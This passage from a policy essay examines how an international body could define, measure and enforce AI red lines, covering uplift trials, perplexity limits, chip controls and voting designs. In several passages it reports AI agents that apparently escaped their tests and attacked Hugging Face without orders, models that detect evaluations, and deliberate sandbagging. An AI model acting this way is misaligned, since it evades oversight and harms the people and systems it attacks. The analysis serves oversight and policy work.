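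The critics were right about the wording, and Segerie was right that an arbitrary threshold can still be useful. But the comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it looks, because engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model, so a technical body would first have to find something it can count.

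The summer's attack on Hugging Face shows why that choice matters. The IDAIS line on cyberattacks covers any system *able* to cause serious losses by itself. The agents acted without orders but apparently did limited damage, so readers could disagree about whether they crossed the line or only came close.

### What the Athens Roundtable added

The most detailed attempt to list unacceptable risks came from 76 experts who met in London at the Athens Roundtable conference on 4 December 2025. They came from 16 countries and included staff of AI companies and government testing institutes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, summarises their discussion. The ideas it reports had notable support in the groups that discussed them, but the participants did not all agree on them.

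They found candidate red lines in seven areas: manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military AI, and human rights. Some are specific enough to check. One would let AI recommend an action on a power grid but require a person to carry it out. Another would bar developers from letting a model update its own weights while it is running. Others would cover too much. One would stop models from producing any formula, molecular structure or protein sequence that someone could use to make a weapon. Read literally, that might include a good deal of ordinary biology.

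The participants acknowledged several obstacles. Any limit on self-improvement will look arbitrary, because AI already helps to build better AI and the process is gradual. Governments may claim exemptions for national security. Even the ban on AI control of nuclear weapons is hard to verify, because an officer who approves every recommendation without thinking leaves the real decision to the machine. Many participants feared that red lines would be purely symbolic unless someone could check compliance by technical means.

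The participants reached a strong consensus that governments should require independent testing before a model's release. They also suggested that governments could write red lines into their purchasing rules and existing industry regulations instead of waiting for a universal treaty. They recommended "uplift studies" to find out whether a model adds to a dangerous ability. These studies compare how well people alone, people using AI, and AI alone perform a task.

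### Turning one line into a test

An uplift study could make the ban on helping with biological weapons testable. The rule below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

The rule has to define the harm first. "Facilitating" a biological weapon is too broad, because a search engine or a textbook does that too. A narrower definition would cover only models that make it substantially more likely that someone without laboratory training could produce a virus able to kill many people.

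Nobody can ethically test this directly, so the testers need an indicator. They could ask volunteers with no laboratory experience to grow a harmless virus that requires similar skills. All the volunteers would have the internet, and half would also have the model. That half would use a version without safeguards, since the rule concerns what the model can do. The indicator is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

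The threshold could be an increase of 10 percentage points. This number is as arbitrary as Segerie's, but some reasons for choosing it are better than others. If 20 people a year tried to make a weapon, a 10-point increase would mean two more successes, which would be far too many. The number is defensible only if the exercise covers a small part of the work, so that most people who completed the exercise would still fail later.

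Next comes the margin of error. Suppose that 10 of 200 people succeed without the model (5%) and 28 of 200 succeed with it (14%). The increase is 9 points, just under the threshold. But some of the difference may be luck, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 200) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 points

The true increase is therefore plausibly anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. Because that range includes values on both sides of the 10-point line, the model passes if regulators have to prove that it crossed the line, but fails if the developer has to prove that it did not, as IDAIS proposed. With a result this close to the line, the testers would need about 6,500 people in each group to bring the top of the range below 10.

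A sensible rule would therefore allow for an uncertain result. It could clear a model if the whole uncertainty range is below the threshold, stop it if the whole range is above, and permit only limited use if the range includes the threshold, while testers gather more evidence.

The rule must also specify who runs the test. Two government institutes from outside the developer's country could each run the same trial, and the international body could check that they followed the same procedure. Alternatively, governments could license private organisations to certify models, an option the Athens participants discussed. That might expand testing faster, but a company that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. Either way, a trial with hundreds of volunteers takes time, so developers would need a quick automated test to identify which models require one.

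Last, the rule needs a consequence. The developer might have to stop training and selling the model and lock away its weights, with penalties if it refused. A milder rule would permit release once a second trial showed that safeguards kept the increase below the threshold. The International AI Safety Report (2026) found that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The stricter rule might have kept those models off the market if developers bore the burden of proof.

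These choices are partly scientific and partly political. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere can work out together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require. But Dong considers it naive to expect verification to remove all the politics from deciding where to draw the lines and whose data the testers use.

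### Why the measurement may fail

Even a well-run trial can give the wrong answer, because volunteers in a supervised laboratory may do better or worse than a determined criminal with a year to spare. Cheaper tests, such as sets of exam questions, are even further from real life. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the Safety Report's warning of an "evaluation gap", which means that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict risk. A model may also improve after its release, when users find better instructions or connect it to new tools. Tests can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but they cannot rule one out.

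A model may affect the result if it can tell that it is being tested. The Safety Report found that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The UK AI Security Institute tested the alignment of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

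If a model behaves well in nearly every test but also suspects nearly every time that it is being tested, the results give little idea of what it would do unobserved, even though suspicion does not necessarily change its behaviour. This is the biggest problem for red lines about behaviour. A model that never copies itself during an evaluation might never do so at all, or might refrain only because it expects someone to be watching.

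Lines about capability are somewhat more reliable, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks, though it can hide one by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The fifth IDAIS line was meant to address this danger. It is the hardest of the five to check, since a system that had crossed it would be good at convincing testers that it had not. Records of real use can help, because a company's logs may show a model doing something it never did in a test, but by then the line has already been crossed.

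Regulators could try to avoid this problem by measuring what goes into a model. The IDAIS scientists proposed that governments register models above a certain amount of computing power or level of capability. Computing power is fairly easy to count, and a model cannot disguise it. But the Athens participants warned that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A threshold at that level would have missed these models, some of which were among the most capable in the world.

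### The dispute over perplexity

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that Pachocki had suggested perplexity as the measure.

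Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word, gives every possible word a probability. (In practice, models work with pieces of words, called tokens.) The score depends on the probabilities that it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word. For example, a model might give the words in a four-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better predictions, and a model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would score 2. A limit would presumably bar companies from going below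 a set score until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

Perplexity is attractive compared with the virus trial because a computer can calculate it automatically, without volunteers or dangerous material. It also gives a continuous scale, so companies could agree on a series of limits before reaching them.

Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. This can make it far better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting the next word. Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. For instance, a company could make its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages while leaving its useful skills intact.

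Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could keep improving their models without bringing them closer to the limit. This is a serious drawback for a safety measure, especially if Tucker and colleagues are right that the agents in the summer's break-in did what reinforcement learning had rewarded.

Perplexity is also too general to show whether a model has crossed a particular red line. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in virology if one developer had removed the relevant papers from the training data. Perplexity would be more useful as one of several triggers for slower, more specific tests, alongside scores on practical tasks that reinforcement learning does improve. The two companies may not be far from such a compromise, since Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to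 collaborate.

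## Could the body enforce red lines?

Measuring AI capabilities, even perfectly, would not stop anyone from crossing a red line. The WHO can impose almost no sanctions, so an AI body modelled on it would have to get its enforcement powers from elsewhere.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, concludes that the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and notes that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It lists developments that might change this conclusion, including AI systems that nobody could control or contain, and deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. Neither looks remote after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests and Hugging Face could not at first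 tell who had attacked it.

### Eight powers, from weak to strong

The weakest power in the table costs a violator only its reputation. The strongest can end in sanctions or military action.

| Power | A body that has it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Publish findings | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Audits how well each country oversees aviation and publishes the result |
| Name violators | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Lists countries with weak controls on money laundering |
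| Recommend action | WHO | Advises governments in an emergency; they may ignore the advice |
| Make rules that bind unless a state opts out | WHO, ICAO | A rule applies to every member that does not reject it or declare a difference |
| Certify countries | US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Rates whether other countries meet ICAO's standards |
| Restrict trade | Members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Refuse to trade the controlled chemicals with non-members |
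| Inspect sites | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Send inspectors to check what states have declared |
| Refer a case to the UN Security Council | IAEA | The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force |

Publicity can hurt a country if others act on it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 without a treaty to fight money laundering, sends experts from some members to evaluate others. They check whether a country has the right laws, then use 11 tests to check whether those laws work. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list". FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks become wary of customers in listed countries. In 2021, the International Monetary Fund published an estimate that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by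 7.6% of its GDP on average.

FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many still did little to catch launderers. An AI list might likewise lead governments to pass licensing laws that they rarely apply. It would probably also be weaker than FATF's, because banks have legal reasons to avoid dirty money, while a business that wants a cheap and capable model has no comparable reason to avoid one from a listed country.

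A recommendation can achieve less than a list, even though it tells governments what to do. Governments have restricted travel against the WHO's advice, for example. Opt-out rules are firmer, and the Montreal Protocol allows some decisions with no opt-out. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the elimination of a chemical the treaty already controls, and the decision binds even those that voted against it. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment that each country must ratify. An AI treaty could similarly let members lower the threshold for an existing red line by vote, but require an amendment to create a new one.

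### Landing rights and ozone

Aviation shows how an organisation with no power to punish can still get its standards enforced. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how national regulators act on ICAO's standards. If the FAA finds that a country's oversight falls short of those standards, it can restrict that country's airlines. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country has to meet at least some of the standards for its airlines to fly to the biggest markets.

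In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India's safety rating. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. India hired more safety inspectors and regained its earlier rating in April 2015. Countries that want to comply can also get help. After a 2016 audit found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO's staff and specialists from four countries went there to train officials.

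The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, probably has the best record of any treaty with trade measures. Its members may not trade the chemicals it controls with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a strong reason to join. Richer members also pay for poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Every UN member state has joined, and the world has stopped using about 99% of the chemicals. American manufacturers supported the treaty partly because they wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits.

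AI companies might support common rules for the same reason, but two other conditions would be harder to reproduce. Manufacturers could replace most ozone-destroying chemicals at a tolerable cost, whereas a company has no substitute for a more capable model. Cheating on the treaty also leaves evidence in the air, which an illegal training run would not. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities tightened enforcement.

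### Inspectors and the Security Council

IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and checked over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. In Iran they found traces of uranium at sites the government had not declared, and the agency spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 its 35-country board of governors found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

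Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. Murphy's (2026) *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the board referred the case in September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Security Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any penalty. It met in October, but NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* describes the referral as largely symbolic. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in mid-November the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material.

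This is a harsh test of inspection, since Iran argues that the attacks have made access impossible. In earlier cases, Romania and Libya cooperated once their violations were known, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors in Iran found the uranium traces, but the system broke down over what governments would do about them.

The OPCW has had more success with willing countries than with unwilling ones. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every chemical weapon its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Any member can also formally demand a search of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the other has no right to refuse. No member is known to have used this power, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but OPCW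 investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin, a nerve agent. In 2021 the other members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's vote.

An AI inspector could also see company methods that may be as sensitive as the violation itself. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Trager and colleagues add that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. An inspector who learns how a frontier model works could help another country build one.

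### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues try to reduce this risk by leaving the inspection of companies to their own governments. They work out in detail the import restrictions that Ho and colleagues had suggested, and propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, as ICAO and FATF assess them. The scheme has four steps:

- The organisation sets minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
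- Each country writes the standards into its law and licenses its own developers and large data centres.
- The organisation checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the country really applies it.
- Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

A small country without specialists could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly, though its own courts would still impose any penalties.

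The proposal includes a clever optional rule that a country must enforce the trade restrictions itself to keep its certificate. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under this rule, restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to organise to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could also collapse quickly, because if one very large market left, others might follow.

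Some evidence supports using trade to enforce red lines. The proposal cites a 2022 review of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But trade restrictions would be harder to enforce for AI than for aviation, because a border official can see an aircraft land but can't see which AI model helped to design a car. Certified wood also looks like any other wood, so the Forest Stewardship Council tracks each shipment through a chain of certified businesses. A similar system for AI would require companies to keep records of every AI model that they or their suppliers used.

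The proposal's example thresholds are also out of date. It suggests licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the 10²⁶ that many governments later chose. By 2026 the lower figure would probably have covered many models well behind the frontier. Trager and colleagues expected the number to change over time, so this is a reason to let a technical body set it rather than an objection to certification.

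The scheme leaves out military AI, where its proposers expected slower progress, and this limits what it could do about some of the worst uses. Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence points out that ICAO can easily tell civilian aircraft from military ones, whereas the same general-purpose model can serve a hospital or an army.

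### Four institutions and a supply of chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, relies on chips more than on trade in finished products. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* divides the work among four institutions:

| Institution | Its job |
|---|---|
| National regulators | Assess the risks of large training runs in advance, audit data centres and decide whether a model is safe enough to release |
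| International AI Agency | Agree common safeguards, monitor companies and data centres, and help to spread the benefits of AI |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Bar sales of large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that do not meet the agency's safeguards |
| US-led partnership of allied governments and companies | Carry out frontier training runs at a few highly secure sites |

The first three depend closely on one another. National regulators would collect the facts, the agency would check that countries were applying the same rules, and chip-producing states would cut off chip supplies to countries that were not. The partnership would reduce the number of projects to monitor. Belfield models the agency and the chip agreement on the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without approved safeguards.

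Chips are a promising place to apply pressure because so few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Advanced chips also become outdated within a few years, so a country could not protect itself for long by stockpiling them.

Belfield would start with a register of chips, compiled from reports by as few as six companies. Later, a computer could send a coded challenge to a chip and time the reply, since a reply from a chip smuggled to another continent would arrive slightly late. Eventually a chip might need regular electronic permission to keep working. Inspectors visiting a data centre could then check only a random sample of chips for tampering, without looking at the model the chips were running.

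These measures would work best against countries that import chips and have no leading developers. They would put little pressure on the United States, which designs most of the chips, hosts many of the leading AI companies and would lead the partnership. Belfield acknowledges that outsiders could resent the division, as many resent the privileges of the nuclear powers, and that chip controls encourage smuggling and the growth of rival industries.

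The plan also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous data centres. Belfield says the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers found ways to do more with less computing power, and they have. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to produce would take 10²⁴ four years later, which would put it within reach of far more developers. Chip controls can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but each year they would have to cover more data centres, including smaller ones.

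### Should the people who find a violation also punish it?

A body that both assessed models and penalised violators would be hard to ignore. Governments can read a report from the UN Panel and do nothing, but they would have to respond if a finding led to a country losing its certificate. The assessors would also know the model well enough to choose a sensible remedy, and they could act without first explaining the evidence to a second organisation.

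When a finding has serious consequences, people have a reason to attack whoever makes it. After the September vote, Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and said it had ruined confidence in the IAEA's impartiality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The OPCW has faced more serious attacks. Its members removed its first director-general, José Bustani, in 2002 after a campaign by the United States. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers for trying to hack into the OPCW's headquarters while it was analysing the poison from an attack on a former Russian spy in Britain. An AI company could use gentler methods, such as hiring the best assessors or funding their research.

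Ho and colleagues proposed a scientific commission separate from the organisation that would set and monitor standards, but warned that it would still have to resist politicisation. Separation gives only partial protection against such pressure. The WHO's cancer agency, IARC, has no regulatory power, yet Monsanto prepared a campaign against its 2015 finding on the weedkiller glyphosate before the finding was announced. The company had good reason to expect that courts and regulators elsewhere would use it.

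Separating the jobs is still the better choice, provided that governments must respond to expert findings. The IAEA comes close to this arrangement. Its inspectors and director-general report what they have found, and the IAEA (2026) board called this "objective technical reporting" in a June resolution. The board decides whether the facts amount to a breach. If they do, the agency's statute requires the board to report the breach to the Security Council, which decides on any penalty.

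In Iran's case, that compulsory report took 15 months. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of four countries, recounts how the board held back at meeting after meeting to give Iran more time. It argues that the inspectors "have done their job" and that the board should now do its own. Waiting may have been reasonable diplomacy, but it shows that a duty is easy to postpone when it has no deadline.

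A treaty can instead make the penalty take effect unless governments vote to stop it. Under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, if a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful, and Iran still did not comply, keeping the inspectors out.

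An AI agreement could combine an expert finding with such a default. For example, an independent panel might find that a model had crossed a capability threshold, publish its evidence and state how confident it was. Governments would have 14 days to meet. Unless a majority objected, every member would suspend sales of the model until its developer fixed the problem. The treaty would set the penalty in advance, so the experts would not choose it. They would still come under pressure, because everyone would know what their finding would trigger. Fixed terms of office and a second team to check the evidence would help them resist it.

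### How large a penalty is enough?

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the expected cost of crossing the line exceeds the gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company could earn an extra $2 billion by secretly training a model past an agreed limit, that inspectors have a 20% chance of catching it, and that the fine is $5 billion.

expected penalty = chance of detection × penalty = 0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion

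The company would cross the line, since it expects to gain twice as much as it loses. To deter it, regulators would have to raise the fine above $10 billion or the chance of detection above 40%.

However, detection does not guarantee punishment. If better inspections tripled the chance of detection to 60%, but governments punished only one in three of the violators they caught, the expected penalty would still be 0.6 × ⅓ × $5 billion = $1 billion. The extra inspections would not strengthen deterrence, because governments would too often fail to punish violators. This is the strongest practical argument for penalties that apply by default.

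Regulators can also shut down the model, which removes the danger and can take away what the company gained. If a company that is caught must pay the fine and shut down the model before earning anything from it, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 40% to about 29%, assuming that detection always leads to punishment.

Very large fines can hurt law-abiding companies when the test is unreliable. If assessors wrongly accused 5% of these companies, each would face an expected loss of $250 million. Some might move to a country outside the agreement. Penalties may not deter a government pursuing a military advantage, because it might value the advantage more than any trade it stood to lose.

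### Models that nobody can recall

Deterrence is least satisfactory for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The body could easily detect a release because it is public, but a penalty cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them online, and Meta's removal requests could not stop the copies from spreading.

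A government can ban a company's app or website, but people who have a model's weights can still run it on their own computers. Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more people could use a dangerous model than could build one. Users can also remove its safeguards and train it further. Trager and colleagues therefore favour controls before and during training.

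Any red line for open-weight models would have to apply before the weights are published. Assessors would need to remove the model's safeguards and have skilled people try to improve its dangerous abilities before testing it, because some users will do both. The developer might first offer the model only through its own servers for several months, so that it could still withdraw the model if users discovered something the tests had missed. The developer could then publish the weights if no serious problems emerged.

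These rules would limit the benefits of open weights, which let researchers examine a model closely and let businesses and poorer countries use AI without depending on a foreign company. Most open-weight models are far from any red line, so the strict tests should apply only to those that a quick screening shows are close to one. A developer outside the agreement could also ignore the tests and publish its weights.

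After such a release, members could still make the model harder to use. Hosting sites could remove it, cloud companies could refuse to run it, and governments could bar businesses from building products with it. A determined criminal would get round these measures. The body's most useful response would then resemble the WHO's work on an outbreak that has already crossed borders. It would tell governments what the model can do, so that software companies could fix the flaws it can exploit and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their customers more carefully.

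## Which countries would have to join, and how would they decide?

A developer could escape most of these controls by working from a country outside the agreement, so the body's power would depend on which countries joined. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN Panel's estimate that the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. In an assembly where each of the 193 UN member states had one vote, the two would have about 1% of the votes.

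### The members it cannot do without

A handful of countries could start assessing threats if they had capable testing institutes and could buy or download the models. A warning system needs many more members, because AI agents can break into computers in any country and the victim may notice the break-in before the developer does.

To enforce red lines, the body would need the United States, China and the places that supply advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips.

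Taiwan would be a problem for a body that copied the WHO's membership rules. It does not belong to the UN, and China's objections have kept it from joining the WHO. But it does belong to the World Trade Organization, which admits "customs territories", and to the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, which admits "economies". Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, used a different arrangement. Tanner and colleagues note that Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

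### One vote for every country

Every WHO member has one vote in the World Health Assembly, and decisions on important questions need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. An AI body with the same rule would have a strong claim to speak for the world's governments. It would also give a vote to countries that will never train a frontier model but may still suffer when one goes wrong. Guterres argued for broad membership in July, saying in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Xinhua reported.

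Giving every country one vote gives each person in a less populous country much more voting power than each person in a more populous one. The least populous two-thirds of UN members have less than a tenth of the world's population.

A universal body might also shift its effort away from assessing threats. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a reasonable priority for a government with little computing power and few AI specialists. But a majority with that priority could gradually turn the body into a development agency, unless the founding treaty protected its original purpose.

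The 193 delegations would also struggle to keep the details of a dangerous model confidential, so they would have to vote on the assessors' conclusions without seeing all the evidence. Equal votes would give the two leading AI powers little reason to join, and either could leave after losing a vote.

### A club of AI powers

The smallest useful group would consist of the United States and China. A slightly larger one might add Britain, France and Canada, where Google DeepMind, Mistral AI and Cohere, respectively, are based.

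The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that rivals can run such a club. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London, and by 1977 they had agreed on common rules for nuclear exports. Many countries that buy nuclear technology have since resented a group that set rules for them without their consent.

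An AI club would have a harder task than the nuclear suppliers, who mainly restrained their customers, because the AI powers would have to restrain their own leading companies. Even a small club could be slow, because the United States or China could block any decision by refusing to agree. Keeping membership small would also be of limited help with secrecy, since each of these two countries most wants to hide its technology from the other.

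### An assembly with a smaller council

The IAEA combines both approaches. All its members meet once a year in a General Conference, while a 35-country Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The outgoing Board usually fills 13 seats with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and within each region. The General Conference elects the other 22. No country has a veto on the Board. The WHO also has a board made up of only some of its members, but it reserves no seats for countries with particular expertise.

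An AI council might, for example, have 25 seats, eight for the leading AI and chip-making countries and 17 for countries that the assembly elects by region. The council could require a double majority, one in each group, so that neither group could impose its will on the other. Similarly, under the Montreal Protocol, the two-thirds vote that tightens controls on a chemical must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest.

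In the AI council, a decision might need 13 of the 25 votes, including five of the eight from leading countries. The elected members could then never pass a decision without the support of most leading countries. The United States and China, even together, could not block a decision that the other six leading countries supported.

Both might refuse to join on those terms. They accept a similar position at the IAEA, but its Board can only report a violation, and the Security Council, where each has a veto, decides on penalties. An AI treaty might need the same compromise for its harshest penalties. That would be a serious weakness, though a tolerable one if the milder penalties still took effect by default.

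| | One vote per country | Club of AI powers | Assembly and council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strong among governments | Weak outside the club | Fairly strong, if elected members outnumber the rest |
| Speed | Slow | Fast only when the United States and China agree | The council can meet within days; new rules take longer |
| Secrecy | Poor, unless evidence stays with the staff | Better, but the main rivals are both inside | Staff hold the evidence and brief the council |
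| United States and China | May join, but have little influence | Both essential | Reserved seats give them a reason to join |

The third design is the most promising, mainly because it lets countries without AI companies take part while giving some protection to countries that have them. Its reserved seats would need regular review, because a country that leads in AI today may not lead in ten years. If the seats were fixed, the council would soon look as dated as the Security Council's permanent membership.

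### The September call

None of the main proposals of 2026 specifies which countries would have to join or how they would decide. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September 2026, leaders ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" for standards and verification, but leave its membership and voting rules open.

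The 22 signatures at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The leaders want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They promise to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI, a promise that may have helped win signatures in Africa and Asia.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the Paris Call at its launch, Hindustan Times noted. France has since signed, and Britain's prime minister took part in the launch meeting, so both countries are plausible members of a future body. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a practical reason for signing, which is that effective safeguards require international cooperation because the risks cross borders. He also said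 governments must keep looking for ways to involve more countries.

### OpenAI's American-led body

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in May that OpenAI supported a formal international body led by the United States, with China as a member. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses.

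In the *Financial Times* in July, Altman called for a "simple framework" built around an American-led forum of governments and independent experts. In their NUS commentary, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall say this would be better than leaving every country to improvise alone. But they point out that Altman did not mention the UN, even though he was writing days before its first Global Dialogue on AI governance.

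OpenAI was right to include China, since a body without it would miss the strongest developers outside the United States. The weak point of the proposal is American leadership, because China has just founded its own organisation and has little reason to accept a lesser role in one led by the United States. OpenAI also has an interest in American leadership, because a body led by its own government would probably treat it more leniently than one in which other countries had equal power.

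### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone furthest in building an institution. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding treaty a year later. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Chinese state television. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

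After signing, three countries must ratify the treaty for it to take effect. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti.ru. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the treaty takes effect, but names no third ratifying country. Delegates have already met in Beijing for what the Tehran Times calls the organisation's first summit (*Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

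According to the lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), every member will sit on the organization's single Council, which can meet only if two-thirds of the members attend. They will try to reach consensus first. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Once all 38 signatories have ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those could carry a decision. With only three members, two could hold a meeting, and both would have to agree.

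These rules are fairly efficient, but they govern an organisation with little power over frontier AI. The treaty covers only civilian uses. Members promise to address AI's risks together, yet the listed functions are mostly sharing technology, training people and aligning standards. Xinhua reported in July that membership would place no "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development. That reassurance helps attract members, but it would be awkward for anyone who later wanted the organisation to enforce a red line.

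At a discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. The point about Africa is weak, because AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counted ten African countries among the first 29, and three more soon followed.

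The absence of Western members is a more serious limitation. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China has also invited the European Union, according to Zerkalo.az, which cited the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. When that report came out, no EU country had joined, and the EU had already signed up to Pax Silica.

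These groups share more members than talk of two blocs suggests. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed both the Chinese treaty and the September call, and Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica. Such countries could carry proposals between the groups and would be natural candidates for elected seats on a council.

### An agency that starts without everyone

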